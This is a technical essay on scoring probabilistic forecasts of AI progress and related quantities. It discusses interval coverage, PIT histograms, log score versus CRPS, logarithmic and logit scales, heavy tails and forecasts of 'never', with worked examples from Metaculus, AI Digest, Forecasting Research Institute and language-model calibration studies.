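The standard error of coverage for n independent intervals with stated probability p is √[p(1 − p)/n], or about 13 percentage points for ten 80% intervals. In Prieto's record, 10 of 32 benchmark outcomes fell between the forecast quartiles. Calibrated forecasts would average 16, and if the outcomes were independent, a count at least this far from 16 would occur about 5% of the time. Many of the questions track the same benchmarks, so the evidence of miscalibration is somewhat weaker than that.

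### Beyond the outermost quantile

Pinball losses, interval scores and slot counts require no assumption about the tails. But they give the same result for two forecasters who gave the same quantiles, even if one considered extreme outcomes plausible and the other ruled them out.

To compute a log score, a full CRPS or the probability of some extreme value, an evaluator has to choose a shape for the distribution beyond the last quantile. Cotra's time horizon forecast, with a median of 24 hours and an 80% quantile of 40 hours, fits several shapes. The chance of a time horizon above 100 hours is about one in 30,000 on a normal curve, one in 100 on a lognormal curve and one in 26 if the upper half of the distribution follows a power law. Cotra chose none of these shapes, so a grade that depends on the shape partly reflects the evaluator's choice.

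Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution to quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution to quantities with only one limit. They warn that the results may be less reliable below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile, regions that together contain half of each forecaster's probability.

### Many medians are not one distribution

Surveys often chart the spread of respondents' medians as a shaded band, which is easy to mistake for a forecast interval. The band shows how much respondents disagree, regardless of how uncertain each one is. If they all extrapolate the same trend, their medians might be nearly identical and the band narrow, even though each respondent considers a wide range of outcomes possible.

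Murphy and colleagues report disagreement between experts separately from each expert's own uncertainty. Their median expert expects generative AI to assist in 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%. Individual uncertainty happens to be similar, with a median lower quartile of 9% and a median upper quartile of 28%. These two quartiles may come from different people, so they aren't necessarily any one expert's interval.

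To combine the two, they fit a distribution to each expert's quartiles and average the distributions, weighting the experts to make the panel more representative. The pooled distribution has quartiles of 7.3% and 34.6%. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. They attribute 53% of the variance to the first term, individual uncertainty, and 47% to the second, disagreement between experts. The pooled standard deviation is 22 percentage points, so these shares correspond to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points. Across all questions that asked for quantiles, the split was 49% and 51%.

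The pooled distribution is itself a predictive distribution, so an evaluator could compute its PIT once the outcome is known. But Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting's result that averaging calibrated distributions this way produces a miscalibrated one. The average is typically too wide, so a poor PIT histogram for the pool wouldn't prove that its members were badly calibrated.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

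The AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI compared the medians with the outcomes. Respondents could also add an 80% interval. The last column gives the share of valid intervals that contained the outcome.

| Quantity | Value when surveyed | Median | Outcome | Coverage of 80% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
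| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |

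The median was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. Five of the six outcomes were above the median. If each outcome were equally likely to fall above or below it, independently of the others, five or more would fall on the same side 22% of the time. The direction of the errors alone is therefore weak evidence of bias, though the revenue error was large.

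Part of that miss came from an outdated starting value. The survey's $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the combined figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, which is 1.36 times as high. Revenue grew 4.75-fold from the corrected start, 1.40 times the 3.4-fold growth that the median implied from the old one. Multiplied together, these two factors make the outcome 1.9 times the median forecast. With the same growth rate and a current starting value, the forecast would have been about $22 billion.

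The accurate FrontierMath median also combines two groups of forecasts whose medians missed in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The median of all responses almost matched the outcome.

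None of these medians can show calibration, because they don't reveal how likely respondents thought revenue above $30 billion was.

The optional intervals provide some of the missing information. Including the 111 intervals for a seventh question, on public concern about technology, 702 of 906 intervals (77%) contained the outcome. That is close to the stated 80%, but the intervals aren't 906 independent tests, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. If all 111 respondents on revenue had given the same perfectly calibrated interval, coverage for that question would have been either 0% or 100%. The evidence comes from only seven outcomes, and from the minority of respondents who chose to give intervals (149 of 380 on RE-Bench).

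The reported coverage for OSWorld may also be based on an outdated outcome. Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, but its appendix still gives the older figure.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public in its first three surveys. Quantile questions may measure skill efficiently. In simulations reported in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, identifying forecasters' underlying skill took fewer quantile questions than probability questions.

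Many of the panel's questions will not resolve for years, but some are already informative. The survey behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* opened on 20 April 2026, when METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December.

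The panel's FrontierMath forecasts also look too low. In the first survey, the median expert expected a best score of 75% by the start of 2031, and only 23% of experts had a median of 90% or more. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score reached 94% by September 2026. If that score counts under the panel's rules, it exceeded most experts' medians more than four years early. The rules matter because, if Epoch AI changes the problem set, the institute will have models tested on the original problems.

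Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, also reviews his own forecasts. Three of the five outcomes fell within his intervals, and the other two, both on benchmarks, were much higher than he expected. Whether three out of five is good depends on the intervals' stated probability. If they ran between his quartiles, which the panel typically asks for, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three outcomes to fall inside. If they were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would expect four, but would still get three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

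A longer record comes from the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which 169 experts and superforecasters took part. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants gave to what happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
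| MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For a continuous benchmark score, such a probability has to refer to a range of values. If it is the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, the superforecasters' PITs for the three benchmarks were 0.91, 0.93 and 0.80, and the experts' were 0.79, 0.75 and 0.57. All six are above 0.5, which again suggests that people underestimated progress, but they come from only three outcomes because both groups forecast the same benchmarks.

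The experts' advantage on AI questions didn't carry over to the full set of questions, where the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors on AI don't reflect a general tendency to underestimate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

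### Language models asked for 90% intervals

Coverage checks are more informative when there are many separate outcomes. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 language models on 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles. The questions cover general subjects, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, rather than AI progress, and their answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 news articles and had to give a 90% interval for each question.

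No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error for a calibrated model would be just under one percentage point. Even if many questions overlap, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the best model's 11-point shortfall. In a separate test without article search, coverage also fell short for 80% and 95% intervals.

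Qin and Andriushchenko also computed the interval score on the logarithms of the limits and outcomes, so that questions with large numbers wouldn't dominate the average. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so an outcome twice the upper limit adds as much to the score as multiplying the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit by 2²⁰, or about a million. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6%) but a clearly better interval score. Sonnet 4.5's intervals were fairly wide but covered only 68.0% of outcomes, so they were often in the wrong place.

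Coverage fell as the true answers grew. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several covered less than half. Some models also had worse interval scores on answers between 0 and 1. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models have trouble judging scale.

Some of this decline may come from sorting the questions by their answers. Suppose a forecaster gives the same correct distribution for every question, a lognormal with a median of about 32,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 logarithms. The forecaster's 90% intervals cover 90% of all outcomes, but they cover every outcome between 10,000 and 100,000 and only 68% of those above 100,000, because all the outcomes that are too high for the interval fall in the top group. Sorting by the middle of each forecast interval would avoid this problem.

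The overall shortfall doesn't depend on such sorting. Another result doesn't either, because it groups questions by how many rounds of searching a model chose to do before answering. Coverage fell from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that models searched longer on harder questions. If so, the models didn't widen their intervals enough to account for the difficulty.

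## Bounded scores, records and the choice of scale

Evaluators often fit a normal distribution to turn a few quantiles into a full forecast, but it suits many AI quantities poorly. Suppose a benchmark record stands at 80%, and a forecaster's median for the record a year later is 92%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A normal curve with these values puts 16% of its probability above 100% and 7% below the current record, though the outcome can't fall in either range. If the evaluator cuts off both ends and scales up the rest to total 1, the density at every possible outcome rises by a factor of 1.29, which improves the log score by 0.26 whatever the outcome. Without this correction, the forecaster is penalized for the evaluator's choice of distribution.

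The real ceiling of a benchmark is often below 100%, because some items have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. If 6% of the items are faulty and a perfect model fails them all, it scores 94%. The floor can also be above zero, since random guessing gets about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test.

Forecasts of records tend to be lopsided, because a record cannot fall below its current value. In the forecast of the COCO object-detection record for June 2021, for example, the upper quartile was six times as far from the median as the lower quartile was. Compute has no upper limit, but it spans orders of magnitude, and the normal curve fitted to the February 2023 compute forecast gave some probability to negative amounts.

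A common remedy is to use a normal curve on another scale, such as the logarithm of compute. The evaluator then has to know which results depend on the scale.

### What a change of scale leaves alone

Taking logarithms, or applying any other increasing transformation, leaves the PIT unchanged because values below the outcome stay below it. Coverage and the number of outcomes between each pair of adjacent quantiles don't change either.

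The log score does change, but by the same amount for every forecaster. If a forecast has density f at the outcome y, its density on the new scale is f(y)/h′(y), where h′ is the slope of h. The log score becomes

−ln f(y) + ln h′(y).

The second term, the logarithm of the Jacobian, depends only on the outcome and the transformation, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from another's. For the February 2023 compute question, switching from base-10 logarithms to petaFLOPS-days adds 11.2 to every log score, but the invented forecast at half the original width still leads the original by 0.25.

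Comparisons with a flat forecast, however, depend on the choice of scale, because a forecast that is flat in petaFLOPS-days isn't flat in their logarithm. If the question's range had run from 10,000 to 1,000,000 petaFLOPS-days, the actual forecast would have beaten a forecast that was flat on a logarithmic axis by 0.38 and one that was flat on a linear axis by 2.29. Prieto's average of 0.701 is measured against flat forecasts, so it depends partly on the axes the question writers chose.

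### What it does to the CRPS

The CRPS measures distance, so its ranking of forecasters can depend on the scale. Suppose two people forecast a training run's compute with single numbers, 4 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the run uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error. In FLOP, the errors are 6 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the lower forecast scores better. In base-10 logarithms, the errors are 0.40 and 0.30, so the higher forecast scores better, because it was wrong by a factor of 2 rather than 2.5.

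The same thing happens with full distributions. The table scores the February 2023 forecast and invented variants with the same median on both scales.

| Width of forecast | CRPS in base-10 logarithms | CRPS in petaFLOPS-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the original | 0.248 | 60,000 |
| Original | 0.165 | 22,000 |
| Half | 0.157 | 16,800 |
| All probability on the median | 0.257 | 25,600 |

On the logarithmic scale, the widest forecast scores slightly better than the one with all its probability on the median. In petaFLOPS-days, the widest forecast's score is more than twice as bad as the other's. Widening a lognormal distribution stretches its upper tail far more than its lower tail in raw units, and the mean of the widest forecast is more than ten times its median.

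Raw scores also give large quantities too much influence on an average. The other question about the largest training run, for January 2022, has a raw CRPS of about 4,400 petaFLOPS-days, a fifth of the 22,000 for February 2023. On a log scale the scores are 0.105 and 0.165. Multiplying a forecast and its outcome by the same number multiplies the raw CRPS by that number, so a forecast of a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that was as good as the 2023 one would have a CRPS of about 40 million petaFLOPS-days. It would count as much in an average as 1,800 questions like the 2023 one. Averaging raw scores across different units makes even less sense, since a benchmark forecast that misses by 20 points would add very little to an average that included either compute question.

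Dividing each CRPS by the width of the question's range, as Metaculus did in its review, removes the units. But the score then depends on the range the question writer chose. Doubling the range halves the score of any forecast that lies well inside it.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty, because outbreaks grow exponentially and countries differ greatly in size. The remedy proposed by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, is to take logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS. They give three reasons:

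- The score becomes a measure of relative error. For a single-number forecast close to the outcome, the difference in natural logarithms is roughly the percentage error.
- It measures how well the forecaster predicted growth. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for two years, to 16 times its starting level. Someone who expected growth of 3.2 times a year predicts 10.2, and someone who expected 5 times a year predicts 25. Both were wrong about annual growth by a factor of 1.25, but in raw units the low forecast has only 64% of the error of the high one. In logarithms the errors are equal.
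- It gives large and small targets similar weight if the uncertainty of forecasts grows in proportion to the quantity.

They tested the third point on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022. Without a transformation, the scores of two-week-ahead case forecasts grew roughly as the 0.88 power of the median forecast. Under that relationship, a target of 100,000 cases has a score about 3,200 times as large as a target of 10. After a log transformation, the two scores differed by a factor of only about 2.

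The seven models in the comparison mostly kept their order on a single target when the scale changed, but their order by average score changed considerably. Forecasts that kept rising after an epidemic had peaked dominated the raw scores, while the logarithmic scale gave more weight to forecasts that missed the start of a wave, when numbers were still low. A similar choice arises for AI revenue, where raw scores mostly reflect forecasts for the largest companies, and logarithmic scores give a small company that unexpectedly triples its sales as much weight as a large one that does the same.

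The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues add a small constant a to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. They find that this makes little difference to quantities above about 5a. If the constant is too small, the smallest targets can dominate the overall score. One simple model in their comparison often gave a substantial probability to there being zero cases, and its scores worsened on the logarithmic scale because that scale puts zero very far from any ordinary number.

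Taking the logarithm of the CRPS after scoring, rather than of the forecast and outcome before scoring, makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the logarithm of the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, forecasters got the best expected score by reporting a standard deviation of 0.9, so the rule rewarded overconfidence. Dividing the forecast by the eventual outcome to get a "percentage error" can also make a score improper. Dividing by the latest value known when the forecast was made is safe, because the forecaster already knows that value and can't influence it.

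### Percentages and the logit scale

For percentages, the usual transformation is the logit, ln[s/(100 − s)], where s is the score in percent. It stretches both ends of the scale, so a forecast that is normal on the logit scale puts no probability below 0% or above 100%. Going from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.70, larger than the 0.41 step from 50% to 60%, because it halves the number of failures.

In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast missed the SWE-bench Verified outcome by 7.1 percentage points and the OSWorld outcome by 12.6. On the logit scale, the errors are almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.57. The choice of scale can also change which of two forecasts ranks as more accurate. If the outcome is 97%, a forecast of 99.5% is closer in percentage points than one of 93%, but its error on the logit scale is twice as large, because 99.5% implies one sixth of the actual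 failures and 93% implies a little over twice as many.

If a benchmark has a floor b and a ceiling c below 100%, the transformation becomes ln[(s − b)/(c − s)]. The result is sensitive to the ceiling. For a forecast of 90% and an outcome of 92%, the error is 0.25 with a ceiling of 100% and 0.72 with a ceiling of 94%. If a model then scores 95%, the 94% ceiling was wrong and the formula is undefined. The evaluator should therefore set the ceiling before the outcome is known and leave some margin. Bosse and colleagues say that the definition of a transformation must not depend on the forecasts or on anything unknown when forecasters made them, which rules out estimating the ceiling from later scores.

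### Scores that adjust for uncertainty

An evaluator can also change the score instead of transforming the quantity. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) defines a score as locally scale invariant if a small error in a forecast's centre or width, proportional to the true standard deviation, worsens the expected score by the same amount at any scale. The log score has this property, but the CRPS doesn't. For example, if two normally distributed quantities have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and a forecaster gives half the correct standard deviation for both, the expected CRPS worsens by about 0.005 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The average CRPS therefore mostly reflects errors on the second quantity. The expected log score worsens by 0.81 on each.

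Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that has the property and, like the ordinary CRPS, needs only a sample from the forecast. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term divides the average distance to the outcome by the average distance between draws, so a forecaster who admitted to great uncertainty pays less for a large miss. The second term charges for that uncertainty, because otherwise everyone would report very wide distributions. For a normal forecast with the right centre, halving the correct width costs 0.23 on average and doubling it costs 0.14, whatever the quantity's scale. The scaled CRPS is therefore stricter about overconfidence than about underconfidence, like the log score but much more mildly.

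In one of their examples, two models forecast two quantities. Both get the centre of the first exactly right, but model A's distribution is ten times narrower than model B's. Both miss the second by more than five standard deviations, and A misses by slightly more. B gets the better score under the ordinary CRPS and the log score because of A's larger miss on the second quantity, but A gets the better score under the scaled CRPS.

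Bosse and colleagues object that the scaled CRPS isn't a measure of relative error and is harder to interpret than the CRPS. For compute or revenue, a CRPS in logarithms is easier to explain and gives comparable weight to questions about quantities of different sizes. The scaled version is more useful when no single transformation suits every question in a set.

### Letting the decision choose the scale

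None of these scales is correct for every purpose. Bolin and Wallin themselves give an example where equal weighting would be wrong, which is forecasting the number of disease cases in each county. A locally scale-invariant score gives more weight to each person in a small county than in a large one, but a health service that has to find hospital beds should probably care about the raw number of people.

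The same reasoning applies to AI. A utility supplying electricity to data centres pays for each missing megawatt, so raw units suit it. Someone who wants to know when training runs will pass a regulatory threshold cares about time. If compute grows fourfold a year, an error of 0.165 in base-10 logarithms is about three months of growth, whether the run is large or small. A company deciding whether a model can work without supervision cares about its failure rate, which favours the logit scale near the top of a benchmark. Bosse and colleagues recommend asking forecast users what matters to them, and suggest that evaluators could also combine scores from several scales with explicit weights. An evaluator with no particular user in mind can report the CRPS on two scales and say whether the ranking changes.

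### Lumps at the current record

No smooth increasing transformation can spread out probability that is concentrated on a single value. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a record won't change, that 30% stays on one value whatever the scale.

The CRPS needs no adjustment when a forecast puts a lump of probability on the current record, because the CDF jumps at that value. Suppose the FrontierMath Tier 4 record is 18.8%, and the forecaster puts 30% on it staying there and spreads the other 70% evenly over the next 40 points. If the record doesn't move, the CRPS is 6.5 points. A forecast that spread all its probability evenly over those 40 points would score 13.3.

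The log score is harder to use, because the density is infinite where a lump of probability sits on a single value. If a platform accepts only smooth curves, the forecaster has to represent the lump as a narrow peak next to the record. A peak 0.1 points wide that holds 30% of the probability has a density of 3 per point, which gives a log score of −1.1 if the outcome falls in it. Narrowing the peak to 0.01 points improves the score to −3.4, although the forecaster's belief about the record is practically the same. To avoid this, an evaluator can ask for the probability of no change separately. The log score is then −ln of that probability if the record doesn't change, and −ln of the density if it rises. This score is still proper, and it removes the incentive to draw a narrower peak.

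Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a cruder safeguard. On a range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the platform adds a density of 0.01 everywhere and limits peaks to about 35. A forecaster who is certain the value won't change must therefore spread the probability over about 3% of the range. For questions with a limited number of possible answers, Metaculus uses probabilities instead of densities.

### The Montezuma's Revenge forecasts

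The two Montezuma's Revenge questions in Prieto's data, for January 2022 and February 2023, show how a record can distort both the PIT and the log score. Both resolved at 43,791, the lower bound of the range, and both have a listed PIT of 0%. Their log scores were 6.82 (the best of all 69) and 5.34, where higher is better.

For January 2022, the forecast's quartiles were 44,322, 45,357 and 140,920. A quarter of the probability lay within 531 points of the record, so the forecasters evidently thought the record might well not change. But the smooth curve gave no probability to values at or below the outcome, so the PIT was 0. The randomised PIT gives a fairer result. If the evaluator counts the lowest quarter of the probability as a forecast of no change, F jumps from 0 to 0.25 at the outcome, and the PIT is a random draw between 0 and 0.25. If the evaluator counts everything up to the median,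 which is only 3.6% above the record, the draw is between 0 and 0.5. The evaluator can't tell from the data which values the forecasters meant as "no change", so has to choose a cutoff and should try both.

The February 2023 forecast was much worse. Its lower quartile was 98,544, more than twice the record, and its median was 1.48 million. Less than a quarter of its probability can count as a forecast of no change, so even the randomised PIT is below 0.25. Replacing both zero PITs would raise the mean PIT of the 32 benchmark questions by about 0.01, too little to affect the evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress.

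Metaculus' question pages show how differently the two scores treat the pair. The pages give the community forecasts, which are a different aggregate from the one Prieto used, and a Baseline score. This score is 50 times the natural logarithm of the forecast's density relative to a flat forecast, averaged over the time the question was open, and its maximum is about 183. The CRPS figures in the table come from joining the published quantiles with straight lines, with the range from 43,791 to 1.5 million rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

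| | January 2022 | February 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower quartile | 46,770 | 137,400 |
| Median | 80,950 | 1,084,000 |
| Probability above 1.5 million | 12.8% | 38.9% |
| Baseline score (higher is better) | 168.0 | 156.4 |
| Approximate CRPS (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* and its counterpart for the later date, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), report Baseline scores that are close to each other and near the maximum, so an evaluator who saw only the log score would consider both forecasts excellent. Yet the CRPS of the second forecast is about five times that of the first, and no better than the 0.35 of a flat forecast that leaves 5% of its probability above the range.

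### Outcomes outside the range

A closed bound is safe if the outcome can't pass it, as with 100% on a benchmark. The current record is a slightly less safe lower bound, because it can fall if someone withdraws a result or corrects faulty test items. Compute and revenue have no natural maximum, so questions about them need an open upper bound.

When an outcome passes an open bound, Metaculus computes the log score as if the forecast were for a yes-or-no question about whether the outcome would be out of range. The CRPS in its 2023 review added up Brier scores only at thresholds inside the range, and an outcome above the range lies above all of them. This table shows the results for three forecasts that spread their in-range probability evenly over a range from 0 to 1.

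| Probability above the range | PIT | Log score | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | infinite | 0.333 |
| 8% | between 0.92 and 1 | 2.53 | 0.282 |
| 40% | between 0.60 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.120 |

The first forecaster ruled out what happened, but their CRPS is only 18% higher than the second forecaster's. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS can seem lenient in such cases, and that whether a miss deserves an extreme penalty depends on the application.

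Neither score depends on how far the outcome passed the bound, so a forecaster who expected a tenfold overshoot gets no more credit than one who expected a slight one. A question writer can make such outcomes rarer by setting a wider range. But because Metaculus limits how high a forecast's peak can be relative to the range, a wider range also forces confident forecasters to spread their probability over more values. For compute, a logarithmic axis reduces this conflict. On an axis spanning four orders of magnitude, the narrowest peak that can hold nearly all the probability covers a factor of only about 1.3.

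## Heavy tails

An open upper bound shows how much probability a forecaster gave to extreme values, but not how quickly that probability shrinks further out. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than exponentially. For example, a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is bell-shaped like a normal curve, but far from the centre the chance of exceeding x falls only in proportion to 1/x³. An outcome more than four units above the centre has a chance of about one in 71 under this distribution, compared with about one in 32,000 under a standard normal.

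Either a forecast or the distribution of outcomes can have heavy tails. A forecaster who uses heavy tails for a quantity that rarely takes extreme values wastes a little probability on them, but one who uses thin tails for a quantity that sometimes jumps will eventually assign almost no probability to the value that occurs.

Benchmark records often stay unchanged for months and then jump, as when OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record from about 2% to roughly a quarter of the problems. Forecasters can allow for such jumps with a heavy upper tail, as they did in the COCO forecast for June 2021. Its upper quartile was 0.25 points above the median, and the outcome was 1.34 points above the median. A normal distribution with the same median and upper quartile would give an outcome that high a chance of less than one in 6,000, but the listed PIT of 0.97 means that the forecast gave it about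 3%.

Whether a revenue forecast is heavy-tailed depends on the scale. A lognormal forecast is heavy-tailed in dollars but thin-tailed in logarithms. Taking logs therefore removes the heaviness that comes from steady compounding, but not the heaviness that comes from sudden changes in the growth rate.

With arrival dates, the heavy tail is usually in the forecast. Suppose training compute has to grow 100-fold to reach some threshold, and the forecaster is unsure of the growth rate. The wait is the distance to the threshold on a log scale divided by the growth rate, so it exceeds t years only if the rate is below distance/t. If the forecaster gives some probability density to rates just above zero, the chance of waiting more than t years falls only as 1/t, which makes the average wait infinite.

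### A normal and a Student t forecast compared

The table shows scores for a standard normal forecast and a t forecast with 3 degrees of freedom, both centred on zero with a scale of 1.

| Outcome | Log score, normal | Log score, t | CRPS, normal | CRPS, t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 8.1 | 9.44 | 9.18 |

Under the log score, the t forecaster loses 0.08 when the outcome is at the centre and gains 4.2 when it is four units out, so one outcome four units out offsets the losses from about 50 at the centre. Under the CRPS, the loss is 0.04 and the gain is 0.20, so one outcome four units out offsets the losses from only about five.

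The formula for the CRPS of a t forecast shows why the gain is so small. For ν degrees of freedom and unit scale, *Scoring rule nets* (2024) gives it as

y[2F(y) − 1] + 2f(y)(ν + y²)/(ν − 1) − 2√ν B(½, ν − ½) / [(ν − 1)B(½, ν/2)²],

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. The first two terms are the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and the last is half the average distance between two draws. For an outcome of 4, these come to 4.06 and 0.83, compared with 4.00 and 0.56 for the normal. The t forecaster gains only from the larger subtraction. However far away the outcome is, the advantage can't exceed 0.83 − 0.56, or about 0.26.

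On average, too, getting the tails wrong worsens the log score much more than the CRPS, which barely changes. If outcomes follow the t distribution, forecasting the normal worsens the log score by 0.65 but the CRPS by only 0.009, about 1% of the correct forecast's average CRPS. If outcomes are normal, forecasting the t worsens the log score by 0.07 and the CRPS again by 0.009.

Part of the difference arises because the t distribution is also slightly wider in the middle. Widening the normal by 13% gives both forecasts the same quartiles. At an outcome of 4, the wider normal has a log score of 7.3 and a CRPS of 3.36, so most of the log score gap remains.

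### What the end bins of a PIT histogram show

Suppose someone always forecasts a standard normal distribution, but the outcomes follow the t distribution. The table compares the results with those of a normal forecast that is 17% too narrow for normally distributed outcomes.

| Share of outcomes above the forecast's | Correct forecast | Thin-tailed forecast | Forecast 17% too narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
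| 90% quantile | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 99% quantile | 1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 99.9% quantile | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

A ten-bin histogram shows only the first row, where the two faults look identical. Its last bin treats a PIT of 0.91 the same as one of 0.99999. With 69 forecasts, the number of questions in Prieto's record, thin tails would put about ten outcomes in each end bin instead of seven, which could easily be chance. But about seven outcomes would fall outside the central 98% interval, compared with the 1.4 expected if the forecasts were correct. An evaluator can see this excess by splitting the end bins or listing the most extreme PITs.

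This works only if the PITs are precise enough. Prieto's figures are rounded, so the two graphics-card misses appear as 0 whether the forecasts gave them a chance of one in 300 or one in a million.

### Forecasts without a finite mean

*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) explains that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The Cauchy distribution, which is a t distribution with 1 degree of freedom, doesn't meet this condition. The average distance between two draws from it is infinite, so the CRPS formula based on draws gives infinity minus infinity. Integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives a finite score for a single outcome, such as 0.44 for a standard Cauchy forecast when the outcome is at the centre. But if the Cauchy forecast is correct, its expected score is infinite, and so is every rival's.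 Average scores would not converge as questions were added, so they couldn't show that the correct forecast was best.

Putting probability on "never" causes a worse failure. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI system will reach some milestone by 2050 and a 20% chance that none ever will. If one reaches it in 2035, every year after 2050 adds a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is infinite. Even a 1% chance of "never" would make the score infinite, so forecasters scored with the CRPS would have an incentive to claim that the milestone is certain to be reached eventually.

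There are three remedies:

- **Transform the quantity.** Taking logarithms turns the power-law tail of a positive quantity into an exponential one, which has a finite mean. It doesn't help with "never", because the logarithm of infinity is still infinite. Scoring one divided by the number of years until the event does help, because "never" becomes zero. This scale gives distant dates little weight, however. The gap between 20 and 40 years is a tenth of the gap between 2 and 4.
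- **Stop at a stated bound.** The evaluator can count only thresholds up to 2100, say, and treat everything later as "not by 2100". In the example, the years from 2050 to 2100 add 2 to the score, while a bound at the year 3000 would add 38. The evaluator should therefore announce the bound before anyone forecasts. The probability beyond it should stay there as a lump. Cutting it off and scaling up the rest would erase the forecaster's doubt that the event will ever happen.
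- **Use the log score.** It needs only the density at the outcome, or the probability of "not by 2100" if the event hasn't happened by then. A correct Cauchy forecast has a finite expected log score of 2.53.

Even when the mean is finite, a heavy tail can change the apparent skill of a forecast. In a simulation for their study of AI weather models, Gneiting and colleagues squared the outcomes, which produced a heavy right tail. The forecasts' skill relative to the distribution of all outcomes fell from 32% to 21%, although they were based on the same information.

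### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the cases that turned out extreme can mislead an evaluator who cares mainly about extremes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster issued the second distribution. An "unconditional" forecaster ignored μ and always issued a standard normal. An "extremist" knew μ but added 2.5 to the mean of every forecast.

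| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | Log score, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log score, top 5% of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
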